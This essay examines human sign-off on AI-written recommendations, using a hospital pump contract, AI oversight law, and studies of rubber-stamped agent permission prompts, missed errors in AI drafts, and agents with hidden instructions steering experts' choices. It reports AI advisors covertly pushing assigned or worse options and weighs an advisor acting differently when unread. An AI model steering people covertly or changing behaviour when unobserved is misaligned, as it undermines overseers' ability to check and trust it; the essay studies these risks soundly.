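# How an AI advisor should write recommendations that a busy human will sign

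## What a signature on an AI recommendation is for

In a growing number of workplaces, an AI system reviews a file, compares the options and recommends what to do, and the recommendation becomes a decision when a person approves it. Employers use such systems to score job applicants, lenders use them to judge loan applications, and other organisations use them for purchasing and casework. Managers often call this having a "human in the loop", and they rely on that person to stop the system's mistakes.

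Software can write a three-page recommendation faster than anyone can read it, and the person who signs has no more time than before. As a result, many people sign after only a glance, or without reading at all. Whoever builds such a system has to decide whether it should write differently, or do something other than write, when the signer is likely to do this.

### The pump contract

Suppose a hospital's purchasing director has two hours a day to approve forty AI-written recommendations, or three minutes for each. One concerns the maintenance contract for the hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The system recommends, with 85% confidence, renewing for three years at $1.2 million rather than for one year at $460,000. The main risk it identifies is that the maker may withdraw the pump, which could leave the hospital paying to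 maintain machines it no longer uses.

The *advisor* is the AI system that writes the recommendation. The *signer* is the director, whose approval turns the recommendation into a decision. A *memo* is any recommendation that comes up for approval, from a one-line prompt to a full paper. The *default* is the option that takes effect if the signer simply approves, here the three-year renewal. Defaults also depend on the approval interface. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an undated University of Kent blog post, notes that a process encourages approval when approving takes one click but rejecting takes several steps or a written justification.

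Suppose the yearly price stays at $460,000, the three-year contract allows no refund, and the maker either keeps the pump in service for all three years or withdraws it after the first.

| | Three-year contract | One year at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Maker keeps the pump | $1.2 million | $1.38 million |
| Maker withdraws it after year one | $1.2 million | $460,000 |

The long contract saves $180,000 if the product stays on the market and wastes $740,000 if it is withdrawn. If the advisor's 85% confidence means a 15% chance of withdrawal, renewing year by year costs $1.242 million on average, which is $42,000 more than the long contract the advisor recommends. The long contract is no longer the better choice once the chance of withdrawal passes about 20%. A director who had heard from a sales representative that the maker was winding the product down would be right to refuse, and the advisor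 may have no way of knowing what the representative said.

The 85% is useful only if the advisor has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If all forty of the day's memos carried 85% and the advisor were perfectly calibrated, about thirty-four would be right and six wrong, but the director couldn't tell which six from the 85% alone. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the director stops. Accepting a wrong recommendation is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. A director who signs everything has a catch rate of zero, never commits underreliance, and is right 85% of the time, which may be why the habit feels comfortable.

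*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it can affect someone who reads every word. An *unread approval* is one given without reading enough to notice a serious error. A better explanation on page two might help a reader with automation bias, but it won't help a signer who stops before reaching it.

### Checking, authorising and answering for the result

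A signature on a memo serves three purposes. It shows that someone other than the author has checked for errors. It authorizes the spending, a power the hospital gave to the director and not to the software. It also identifies who made the decision, so the finance committee knows whom to ask if the pumps end up in storage while the hospital is still paying to maintain them.

Signing a recommendation without reading it cannot stop a serious error, except by luck, and it can make matters worse if other people relax because they believe someone has looked. The University of Kent post describes this effect in blanket review, where staff who must approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations stop looking closely, yet everyone else feels safer because a person is involved. Signing may still provide some check if the signer reads a few memos closely and the author cannot predict which. A human author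 would then have reason to take care over all of them. Whether an AI advisor would respond the same way depends on how its developers trained it.

A signature keeps nearly all of its authority even when the signer hasn't read the document. In 1934 an English court held a café owner to the small print on an order form for a cigarette machine, although she had signed without reading it, and common-law courts still start from that rule. The company that maintains the pumps could hold the hospital to three years of payments, however little of the memo the director had read, but that wouldn't settle who really made the decision.

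When a director signs without reading the memo, the signature still does its third job, but only formally. The director's name is on the contract, and the director can be fired over it. Answering for a decision also means giving reasons, though, and a director who never read the memo can only repeat the advisor's. It is also somewhat unfair that the blame for a bad contract falls on a person who had three minutes to find the flaw.

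An auditor who looks only at the file cannot tell whether the signer read the recommendation, because a careful approval and an unread one leave the same signature, date and binding contract. A bad decision may have to come to light before the hospital learns that the signer wasn't checking the recommendations.

### Completed staff work

Busy people were signing other people's conclusions long before AI. The military calls the ideal "completed staff work", and its best-known statement is a US Army memorandum from the Second World War, commonly attributed to Archer Lerch, later the Army's provost marshal general. Under this approach, a staff officer studies a problem and brings the chief a solution that the chief need only approve or disapprove. The officer works out the details, however perplexing, by consulting other staff officers rather than the chief, and keeps rewriting until a single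 proposed action is left, the best of those considered. Before handing in the paper, the officer should ask whether, in the chief's place, he or she would sign it and stake a professional reputation on its being right.

This assumes that the staff officer has done the work, knows the organisation, has shown the draft to colleagues with reasons to object, and has a career at stake. It also assumes that the chief knows the officer's record, understands the field well enough to say no, can call the officer in to answer a question, and receives few enough papers to read them. Nobody needed to state the last condition, because if a paper took an officer a week to write, only a limited number could reach the chief's desk. An AI advisor removes that limit, and all forty of the director's memos look as finished as the one that took an officer a week.

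The doctrine's handling of doubt also works badly for an AI advisor. An officer who must resolve every question before seeing the chief submits a memo that shows no doubt, and the chief learns of any that remains by knowing the officer or by asking. The pump memo, written to this standard, would propose a three-year renewal and might never mention that the maker could withdraw the pump. In the doctrine's defence, it was meant to spare commanders half-formed ideas and long memoranda, and an advisor that filled forty memos with caveats would bring that problem back. The doctrine also let the chief either approve or disapprove, so a chief who always approves is following only half of it.

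### What the law asks of a reviewer

Legislators have begun to define what a human reviewer must be able to do, mostly for decisions about people. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. It requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to deliver it in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

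Neither article sets a minimum time per case. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a modest demand, since a signer can understand the bias and still have only three minutes. Article 14 requires a specific check only when AI remotely identifies people from faces or other biometric data. At least two people must then separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU institutions' privacy supervisor, the EDPS (2025), has cautioned that adding a human to the process is not a guarantee in itself.

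Under British law, whether a human made a decision depends on what the reviewer did, not just on a signature. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, defines a decision as "solely automated" if no human was meaningfully involved. Approving a recommendation without reading it would presumably leave the decision solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers with automated recruitment tools. Most believed the tools only supported decisions made by their staff, but the evidence indicated that the employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

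Colorado has gone further and put the burden of proof on the organisation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data and generates output, including recommendations, "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main duties begin when the output "materially influences" a decision in a field such as employment, lending, housing or health care. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. California's rules exempt a system if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado's statute has no such blanket exemption, although a company whose reviewers examine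 every output and its inputs, and judge independently, might still argue that the system had no material influence.

The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make that argument harder to win by assertion alone. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter piece for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person counts as a material influence on a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during that decision, unless the organisation shows otherwise. In a worked example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager instead hires the top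 name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal.

The evidence that counts under the statute comes close to defining what it means to read a recommendation. The person deciding must have done "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). They must also have had reasonable time for the review, the authority to conduct it and expertise in the subject. Evidence that the employer decided against the system's output also counts.

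Business groups objected while the rules were still in draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticized an October version that presumed influence whenever the reviewer had seen the output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argued that this presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the reviewer saw the output, not on whether the decision agreed with it, but the complaint still has some merit. If the advisor is right 85% of the time, a careful reviewer will often agree with it, and each agreement needs a record to back it up. Giving credit for disagreement is also risky, because an employer could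 reject some good recommendations to create legal evidence of independence, which would be a form of underreliance. Still, a signature alone cannot show whether anyone read the memo, and probably only the employer could supply that evidence.

Colorado also gives people a right to human review after an adverse decision. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the statute requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence, have access to information about the system's inputs and limitations, and not default to the system's output. Staney adds that AI may not assist in this review. The right applies only as far as is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when a company may decline a request.

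Approving recommendations without reading them could also make an organisation's notices untrue. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required organisations to describe the role of any human reviewer to the person the decision went against, and required these notices to be accurate. In one of its model notices, a school tells a student that a human reviewer "verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. That statement would be false if the reviewer had clicked to approve the decision without checking it.

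Staney reports that the Colorado statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

Neither the EU's rules nor Colorado's would apply to the pump contract, because maintenance purchasing is not on the EU's high-risk list and Colorado's statute concerns decisions about individuals. The director could approve all forty memos unread without breaking either set of rules. The hospital could still use Colorado's list of evidence as a test, asking whether the director looked at anything besides the memo, had time to do so, and knew enough about the equipment to refuse. Most of the forty signatures would fail this test because the director spends only three minutes on each memo.

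## How closely people read before they approve

Researchers use experiments to find out how closely people read what they approve. Some show readers a *planted error*, a known mistake, and count how many readers stop it. Others vary the advice at random and see whether people's decisions change with it.

A bad recommendation can get past a signer in at least three ways. The director may approve the pump contract without reading as far as the warning that the maker could withdraw the pump. The director may read the whole memo but not notice that the yearly price is out of date. Or the director may have heard from the sales representative that the maker is winding the product down, but drop that correct doubt after reading the memo's argument for a three-year contract. These failures need different remedies, although people tend to call them all rubber-stamping.

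### Dangerous commands in a coding tool

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before it acts, in effect a very short memo, which the user approves or refuses.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

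Anthropic put the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%. Adding a human reviewer after the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, assuming that people read no more closely when they know they are the last barrier.

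The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than testers who read, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command, so some of the fall may reflect which testers were counted late in a session. Still, people are unlikely to forget what a dangerous command looks like within fifty prompts, so the fall suggests that many testers had stopped reading. Some may instead have read the command and assumed it couldn't do much harm in a test environment.

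It is hard to tell which way the setting biased the result. People would be less careful in a test environment than with their own code because they have less to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them would have the opposite effect.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it published the study in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers, and poor human review strengthens the case for that change. The post also promotes auto mode as a way to let the agent work unattended for longer. An outside research vendor recorded the approvals, which is some safeguard, but subtler commands might have narrowed the gap between the testers and the check. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is very low, and the company's interest doesn't easily explain it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes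 to live systems.

The post also describes real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

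### Why users reject more plans than prompts

In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex but look harder at plans.

Neither rejection rate measures how often users catch bad proposals. If one prompt in a hundred proposed something the user should stop, a perfect reader would reject 1% of prompts, so a 3% rejection rate is compatible with careful reading. It looks like inattention mainly because of what the 1,053 testers did. A 39% rejection rate doesn't prove close reading, because users may reject a plan to ask for changes, or after seeing from the first line that the agent has misunderstood the job.

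Users may also have more opinions about plans than about permission prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A plan therefore covers something the user has probably thought about, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns work the user has already handed over. Prompts also arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while the user is doing something else.

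The gap shows that people who approve nearly every prompt don't approve everything an AI puts in front of them. We can't tell from it whether the difference comes from the number of requests, their length or the user's interest in the question, because plans and prompts differ in all three. The pump memo is like a plan in that a purchasing director probably has views on contract length, but it was also one of forty that day, which makes it more like a prompt.

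Many users have gone further and stopped the tool from asking for approval. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have at least deliberately chosen not to read, and their employers could in principle see that choice in the settings.

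### Doctors and drafted replies

Permission prompts are short and technical, but Biro and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary memo in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area. The physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One reply misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

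In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 65% of the physicians missed any given error, and only one corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each of the four faulty drafts unedited. Some of them may not have read the draft, and others may have read it and seen nothing wrong, so not reading could explain the misses of at most 45% of the physicians on any one draft. At least 65% missed each error, so on each draft, at least 20% of the physicians made edits but left the error in. They had presumably read at least part of the draft, so a more prominent request to read before sending would probably have helped them little.

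The ketoacidosis draft shows why an attentive reader can miss an error. Its generic advice about stomach viruses could have been sensible for another child, so the reader had to notice what the draft left out. Only five of the twenty did. The researchers suggest that the run of good drafts may also have made the physicians less vigilant. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

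The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Records from live systems show clinicians accepting drafts less readily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) uses audit logs from a large New York City health system to show that 75 healthcare professionals used only 19.4% of AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the model's instructions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

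These records are evidence against the idea that busy professionals accept whatever an AI writes, but they reveal little about how closely people read. A clinician can ignore a draft without opening it. Clinicians may also have left some drafts unused for reasons other than quality, because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. The logs also don't record how many errors clinicians missed in the drafts they used.

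The difference is probably due partly to what happens when the reader does nothing. Biro and colleagues assigned physicians to review drafts, whereas a New York clinician could ignore the draft and write a reply from scratch, and an unused draft had no effect on the patient. The pump memo works the other way, since the director can approve the three-year renewal with one click but has to do extra work to get anything else. The low usage in New York is therefore weak evidence that the director will read closely before approving.

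### Analysts and a coin flip

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from people who were paying attention. Anthropic's summary *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) begins with the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized test of that assumption in the full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

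Researchers gave 50 professional analysts a realistic task using Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a paid advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to expand or end it. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

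For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option as well as the data allowed, without lying or inventing results, and to give way if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational but detailed article on a Chinese news site, breaks the results down by choice.

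| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Change before and after joining, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

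Overall, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. A coin decided which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it about half the time even if it had no influence. A better measure of its influence is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83 points).

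The agent also argued for either expanding or ending the service, but this had a weaker direct effect. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. With only 50 people, chance could explain that difference (p = 0.069). The analysts already had an estimate by then, and the board's threshold left them less to judge. However, the coin had already influenced the estimate. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned, the agent's assigned positions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. A signer who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the estimate would miss the agent's influence on the estimate itself.

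It is harder to say how many of the analysts were persuaded. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that on 39% of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along than being persuaded. The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from 38 cases in which an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One had spent more than forty minutes reading the background and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of the plan. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and these analysts had certainly read the material.

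When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices without looking back at the conversation, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. This is also a problem for an employer in Colorado that wants to prove independent review, because a reviewer could sincerely write a page of reasons that all came from the system.

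The 86% figure measures the agent's influence rather than overreliance, because both options were defensible at every step. Following the agent may even have been sensible. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and according to 凤凰网, six of them made serious errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it. They also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. The analysts chose their own groups, so differences in skill or working habits could explain some of the gap, but the results still give reason to doubt that a signer would do better by ignoring the advisor.

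The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This weakens the protection against choosing whichever analysis makes the data look best, although a 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on such choices. The study's design is a bigger limit. It used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. The agent was also instructed to take sides, which an ordinary advisor may not be. But KIberblick adds that an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91% of runs. An ordinary advisor may therefore push all its users in the same direction, without a coin flip to even out the results.

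When one option is better, the same kind of influence can do direct harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 233 people rated options for a financial or emotional problem before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors secretly aimed to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. Choosing something like a fitness tracker is different from signing a contract as a professional, but these participants had also consulted the advisor and were paying attention.

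Expertise seems to protect people only partly. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often gave up some speed to examine the agent's work. Older research is less encouraging. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In another experiment, a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents as strongly as it influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

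### What each failure would need

A director who doesn't read memos before signing them needs to receive fewer of them, to see the main risk at a glance, or to have protection that doesn't depend on reading. For example, an automated check could block the worst proposals, and a cautious default could limit the damage from the rest.

A director who reads a memo but misses its mistakes needs something to compare it with. If the advisor has used last year's price, the memo will be internally consistent, and only the current price list will show the mistake. The advisor could put the list beside the figure or mark the figure as unconfirmed. A fuller explanation is a poor substitute because, as Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. Opening the price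 list is therefore better evidence that the director checked the figure than how long the memo stayed on the screen.

A second AI to help with the checking may not solve the problem. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers, some alone and some with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant. But help reduced the rate at which people caught wrong answers from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed because help also made people better at judging right answers.

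A director persuaded by a memo may have read every word of it, and more time with the same memo could persuade them further. Including the case for renewing one year at a time could help, as could recording the director's own view before the memo arrives. Neither is certain to work. Explanations can make people defer more, and *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a heart-sound study in which physicians did no better when they formed their own view first.

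These remedies can also conflict. Adding the case for a one-year renewal might help a director who would otherwise have accepted the memo's argument, but it lengthens the memo for a director who has three minutes and was already skipping the second page.

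## Whether the advisor should behave differently when it expects not to be read

An advisor may have good evidence that nobody will read its memo. For example, the hospital's approval log might show that the director spends three minutes on each memo and has approved the last two hundred in a row. The hospital could still have the advisor write exactly as it would for a careful reader. It could instead have the advisor check more and risk less, as someone making the decision would, or write in a way that gets the director to read the memo.

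Whether the advisor should behave differently depends partly on who is really deciding when the director signs without reading. Economists studied this question long before AI advisors existed.

### Who may decide and who does

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. The director has formal authority over the pump contract. But if the director signs whatever the advisor sends, the advisor has real authority over the contract, although nobody at the hospital chose to give the advisor any.

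Their explanation rests on who has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each has to spend effort to raise that probability. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because picking blindly could turn out worse. The boss's expected payoff is

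EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is her gain from her favourite project and g(E) is the cost of her investigation. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match: it is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose, and the second covers those where only the subordinate does.

A boss should investigate until the marginal cost of her effort equals its marginal benefit, (1 − αe)B. That benefit shrinks as her subordinate becomes better informed (higher e) or shares more of her interests (higher α), so a boss who stops reading memos from a reliable subordinate may be acting sensibly. She will also investigate less when she is overloaded, because attending to one subordinate raises the marginal cost of attending to the next. If she loses money while she investigates, she will settle for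 a cursory look.

Approving blindly is safe in this model because of two assumptions. The subordinate's proposal is worth something to the boss on average, and a subordinate who has learned nothing would rather admit it than propose a project. An AI advisor that produces a finished memo every time breaks the second assumption. Aghion and Tirole also describe, in a footnote, how an uninformed boss can protect herself from a harmful project by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules the harm out. The director could likewise refuse to sign any long maintenance contract without a letter from the maker about how long it will support the pump, and reading that letter would take less time than reading the memo.

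In the theory, a boss's inattention also has a benefit that may not carry over to AI. The subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, because the work is more likely to affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded. An AI advisor's effort depends on its training and on how much computing its operator pays for, so the hospital could lose control over its contracts and get no extra effort in return.

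Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, or finding out whom people try to influence. If pump makers started writing their brochures for the advisor instead of the director, the hospital would have fairly clear evidence that the advisor had real authority.

### The case for writing the same memo every time

A director may have decided, reasonably, that most maintenance contracts don't deserve close reading. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who deliberately stay out of minor matters and step in only on important ones, and they distinguish this from rubber-stamping. An advisor that kept demanding attention would override the director's choice about how to spend two hours.

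But delegation is also a reason for more care, since someone who hands over a decision normally expects the other party to make it properly. An unread approval also may not be a considered choice, because the director may be tired by the thirtieth memo. And the finance committee, which gave the director the power to spend, may not have agreed to let the director pass that power on to software.

The advisor could also be wrong about whether the director will read the memo. An approval log records only how long a memo stayed open, and three minutes may be enough for a director who spent an hour discussing the pumps the day before. A wrong guess does little harm if it leads the advisor to confirm a price that the director would have confirmed anyway, because the hospital only wastes a little computing. It is more serious if the advisor leaves out the risk of withdrawal because it expects no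 reader, since a director who does read will decide without the most important fact.

The objection about trust is harder to answer. People learn how an advisor behaves by reading its memos. If it behaves differently when it expects no reader, they can learn little about the unread memos from the ones they read. The advisor would also have to become good at detecting inattention, the same skill it would need to slip something past the director. Training could make this worse. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of itself. Developers who trained an advisor to act differently when nobody is looking, even for good reasons and only in purchasing, might teach it something more general.

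A public rule would weaken this objection. The hospital could announce that the advisor confirms the maker's plans before recommending any contract above $500,000, whether or not anyone will read the memo. An auditor could then check whether the advisor followed the rule. The objection is strongest when the advisor privately guesses about the reader and nobody knows how the guess affected the memo.

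### The case for a decider's care

If the advisor is in effect making the decision, it should arguably ask the maker about its plans, look up the current price, and be wary of commitments the hospital can't undo, as a good decision-maker would. Suppose the advisor could learn for certain whether the maker will withdraw the pump. It would recommend renewing year by year in the 15% of cases where withdrawal is coming and the three-year contract in the other 85%. The average cost would fall from $1.2 million to $1.089 million, so the answer would be worth $111,000. An email to the maker is unlikely to settle the matter completely, but it costs almost nothing.

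When an advisor expects not to be read, checking its work more is easier to justify than recommending less risk. At a 15% chance of withdrawal, renewing year by year costs $42,000 more on average. Some hospitals would pay that to avoid a possible loss of $740,000, and others would not. An advisor that favored the cautious option without saying so would be setting the hospital's policy on risk, which is the finance committee's job. The committee could set a limit on risk itself, or the advisor could recommend the cheaper option and state what the safer one would cost.

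When the advisor is more careful, the director also has less reason to read, as Aghion and Tirole's condition implies. This is a loss because the advisor's checks can miss information that isn't in any file, such as the sales representative's remark to the director.

### The case for writing to be read

The director knows things the advisor doesn't, which is the best reason to try to get the memo read. A warning in the first line that the maker may withdraw the pump takes a few seconds to read and could remind the director of what the representative said. Reading also serves the other purposes of a signature, because a director who has seen the main risk can explain to the finance committee why the hospital accepted it. The advisor can't do that on the director's behalf, however thoroughly it checks.

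The director's two hours limit this approach. If the director spends an extra minute on the pump memo, that minute comes from another memo or from other work. Forty memos that all open with an urgent warning would help the director about as little as forty plain ones, and perhaps less once the warnings became familiar. The advisor, or the software that queues its memos, would have to consider all forty together and decide which ones most need a human reader.

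Getting a memo read can also make the decision worse. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment followed the agent's randomly assigned positions 86% of the time, even though they were working closely with it. A vivid, one-sided memo could get the attention of a director who would otherwise not have read it, and then persuade them. More attention helps only if the memo gives the director what they would need to disagree with it.

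### What each approach could be worth

A simple model allows a rough comparison. It comes from no published source, and its values are invented apart from the catch rate. The average value of one memo to the organisation is

V = p(1 − rf)B − (1 − p)(1 − rd)L − rc

The chance that the advice is right is p, the gain from acting on right advice is B, and the loss from acting on wrong advice is L. The signer reads the memo with probability r. A signer who reads it rejects bad advice with probability d and good advice with probability f, and reading reduces the payoff by c. A rejected memo has a value of zero. The catch rate, which is the chance that bad advice is rejected, is rd.

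Suppose the advice is right 95% of the time, right advice gains $10,000, and wrong advice loses $100,000. Suppose also that signers catch wrong advice at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers and, for now, that reading is free and readers never stop good advice. Per recommendation, right advice then brings in $9,500 on average (0.95 × $10,000), and wrong advice that gets past the signer costs $4,320 on average (0.05 × 0.864 × $100,000). The average net gain, V, is therefore $5,180.

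| Change | Value per memo | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,180 | |
| Catch rate doubles to 27.2% | $5,860 | $680 |
| Advice is right 98% of the time | $8,072 | $2,892 |
| Loss from wrong advice falls to $20,000 | $8,636 | $3,456 |

The catch rate would have to reach about 71% to do as much good as raising accuracy to 98%, and about 83% to do as much good as the smaller loss. This comparison is a little unfair to the signer, because going from 95% to 98% accuracy means removing three-fifths of the advisor's errors, which may be much harder than doubling a low catch rate. The table also leaves out the drawbacks of each improvement. A contract that is easier to leave, for example, will usually offer a smaller gain. With these values, cutting the loss to $20,000 would be worthwhile if it reduced the gain from $10,000 to $6,400, but not if it reduced the gain to $6,000.

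If nobody reads the recommendation, r is zero, d, f and c drop out of the formula, and the value is pB − (1 − p)L, or $4,500. Putting the risk first, adding the opposing case or rewriting every sentence would not change that value unless the new wording got somebody to read. Better accuracy would still raise it to $7,800, and the smaller loss would raise it to $8,500.

The same catch rate can also come from different reading habits. If 13.6% of signers read the memo and all of them spot the error, clearer wording wouldn't help, and the only way to catch more errors would be to get more people to read. If everyone reads it and only 13.6% notice the error, clearer wording could in principle raise the value to as much as $9,500. A hospital that knows only its catch rate can't tell which situation it is in.

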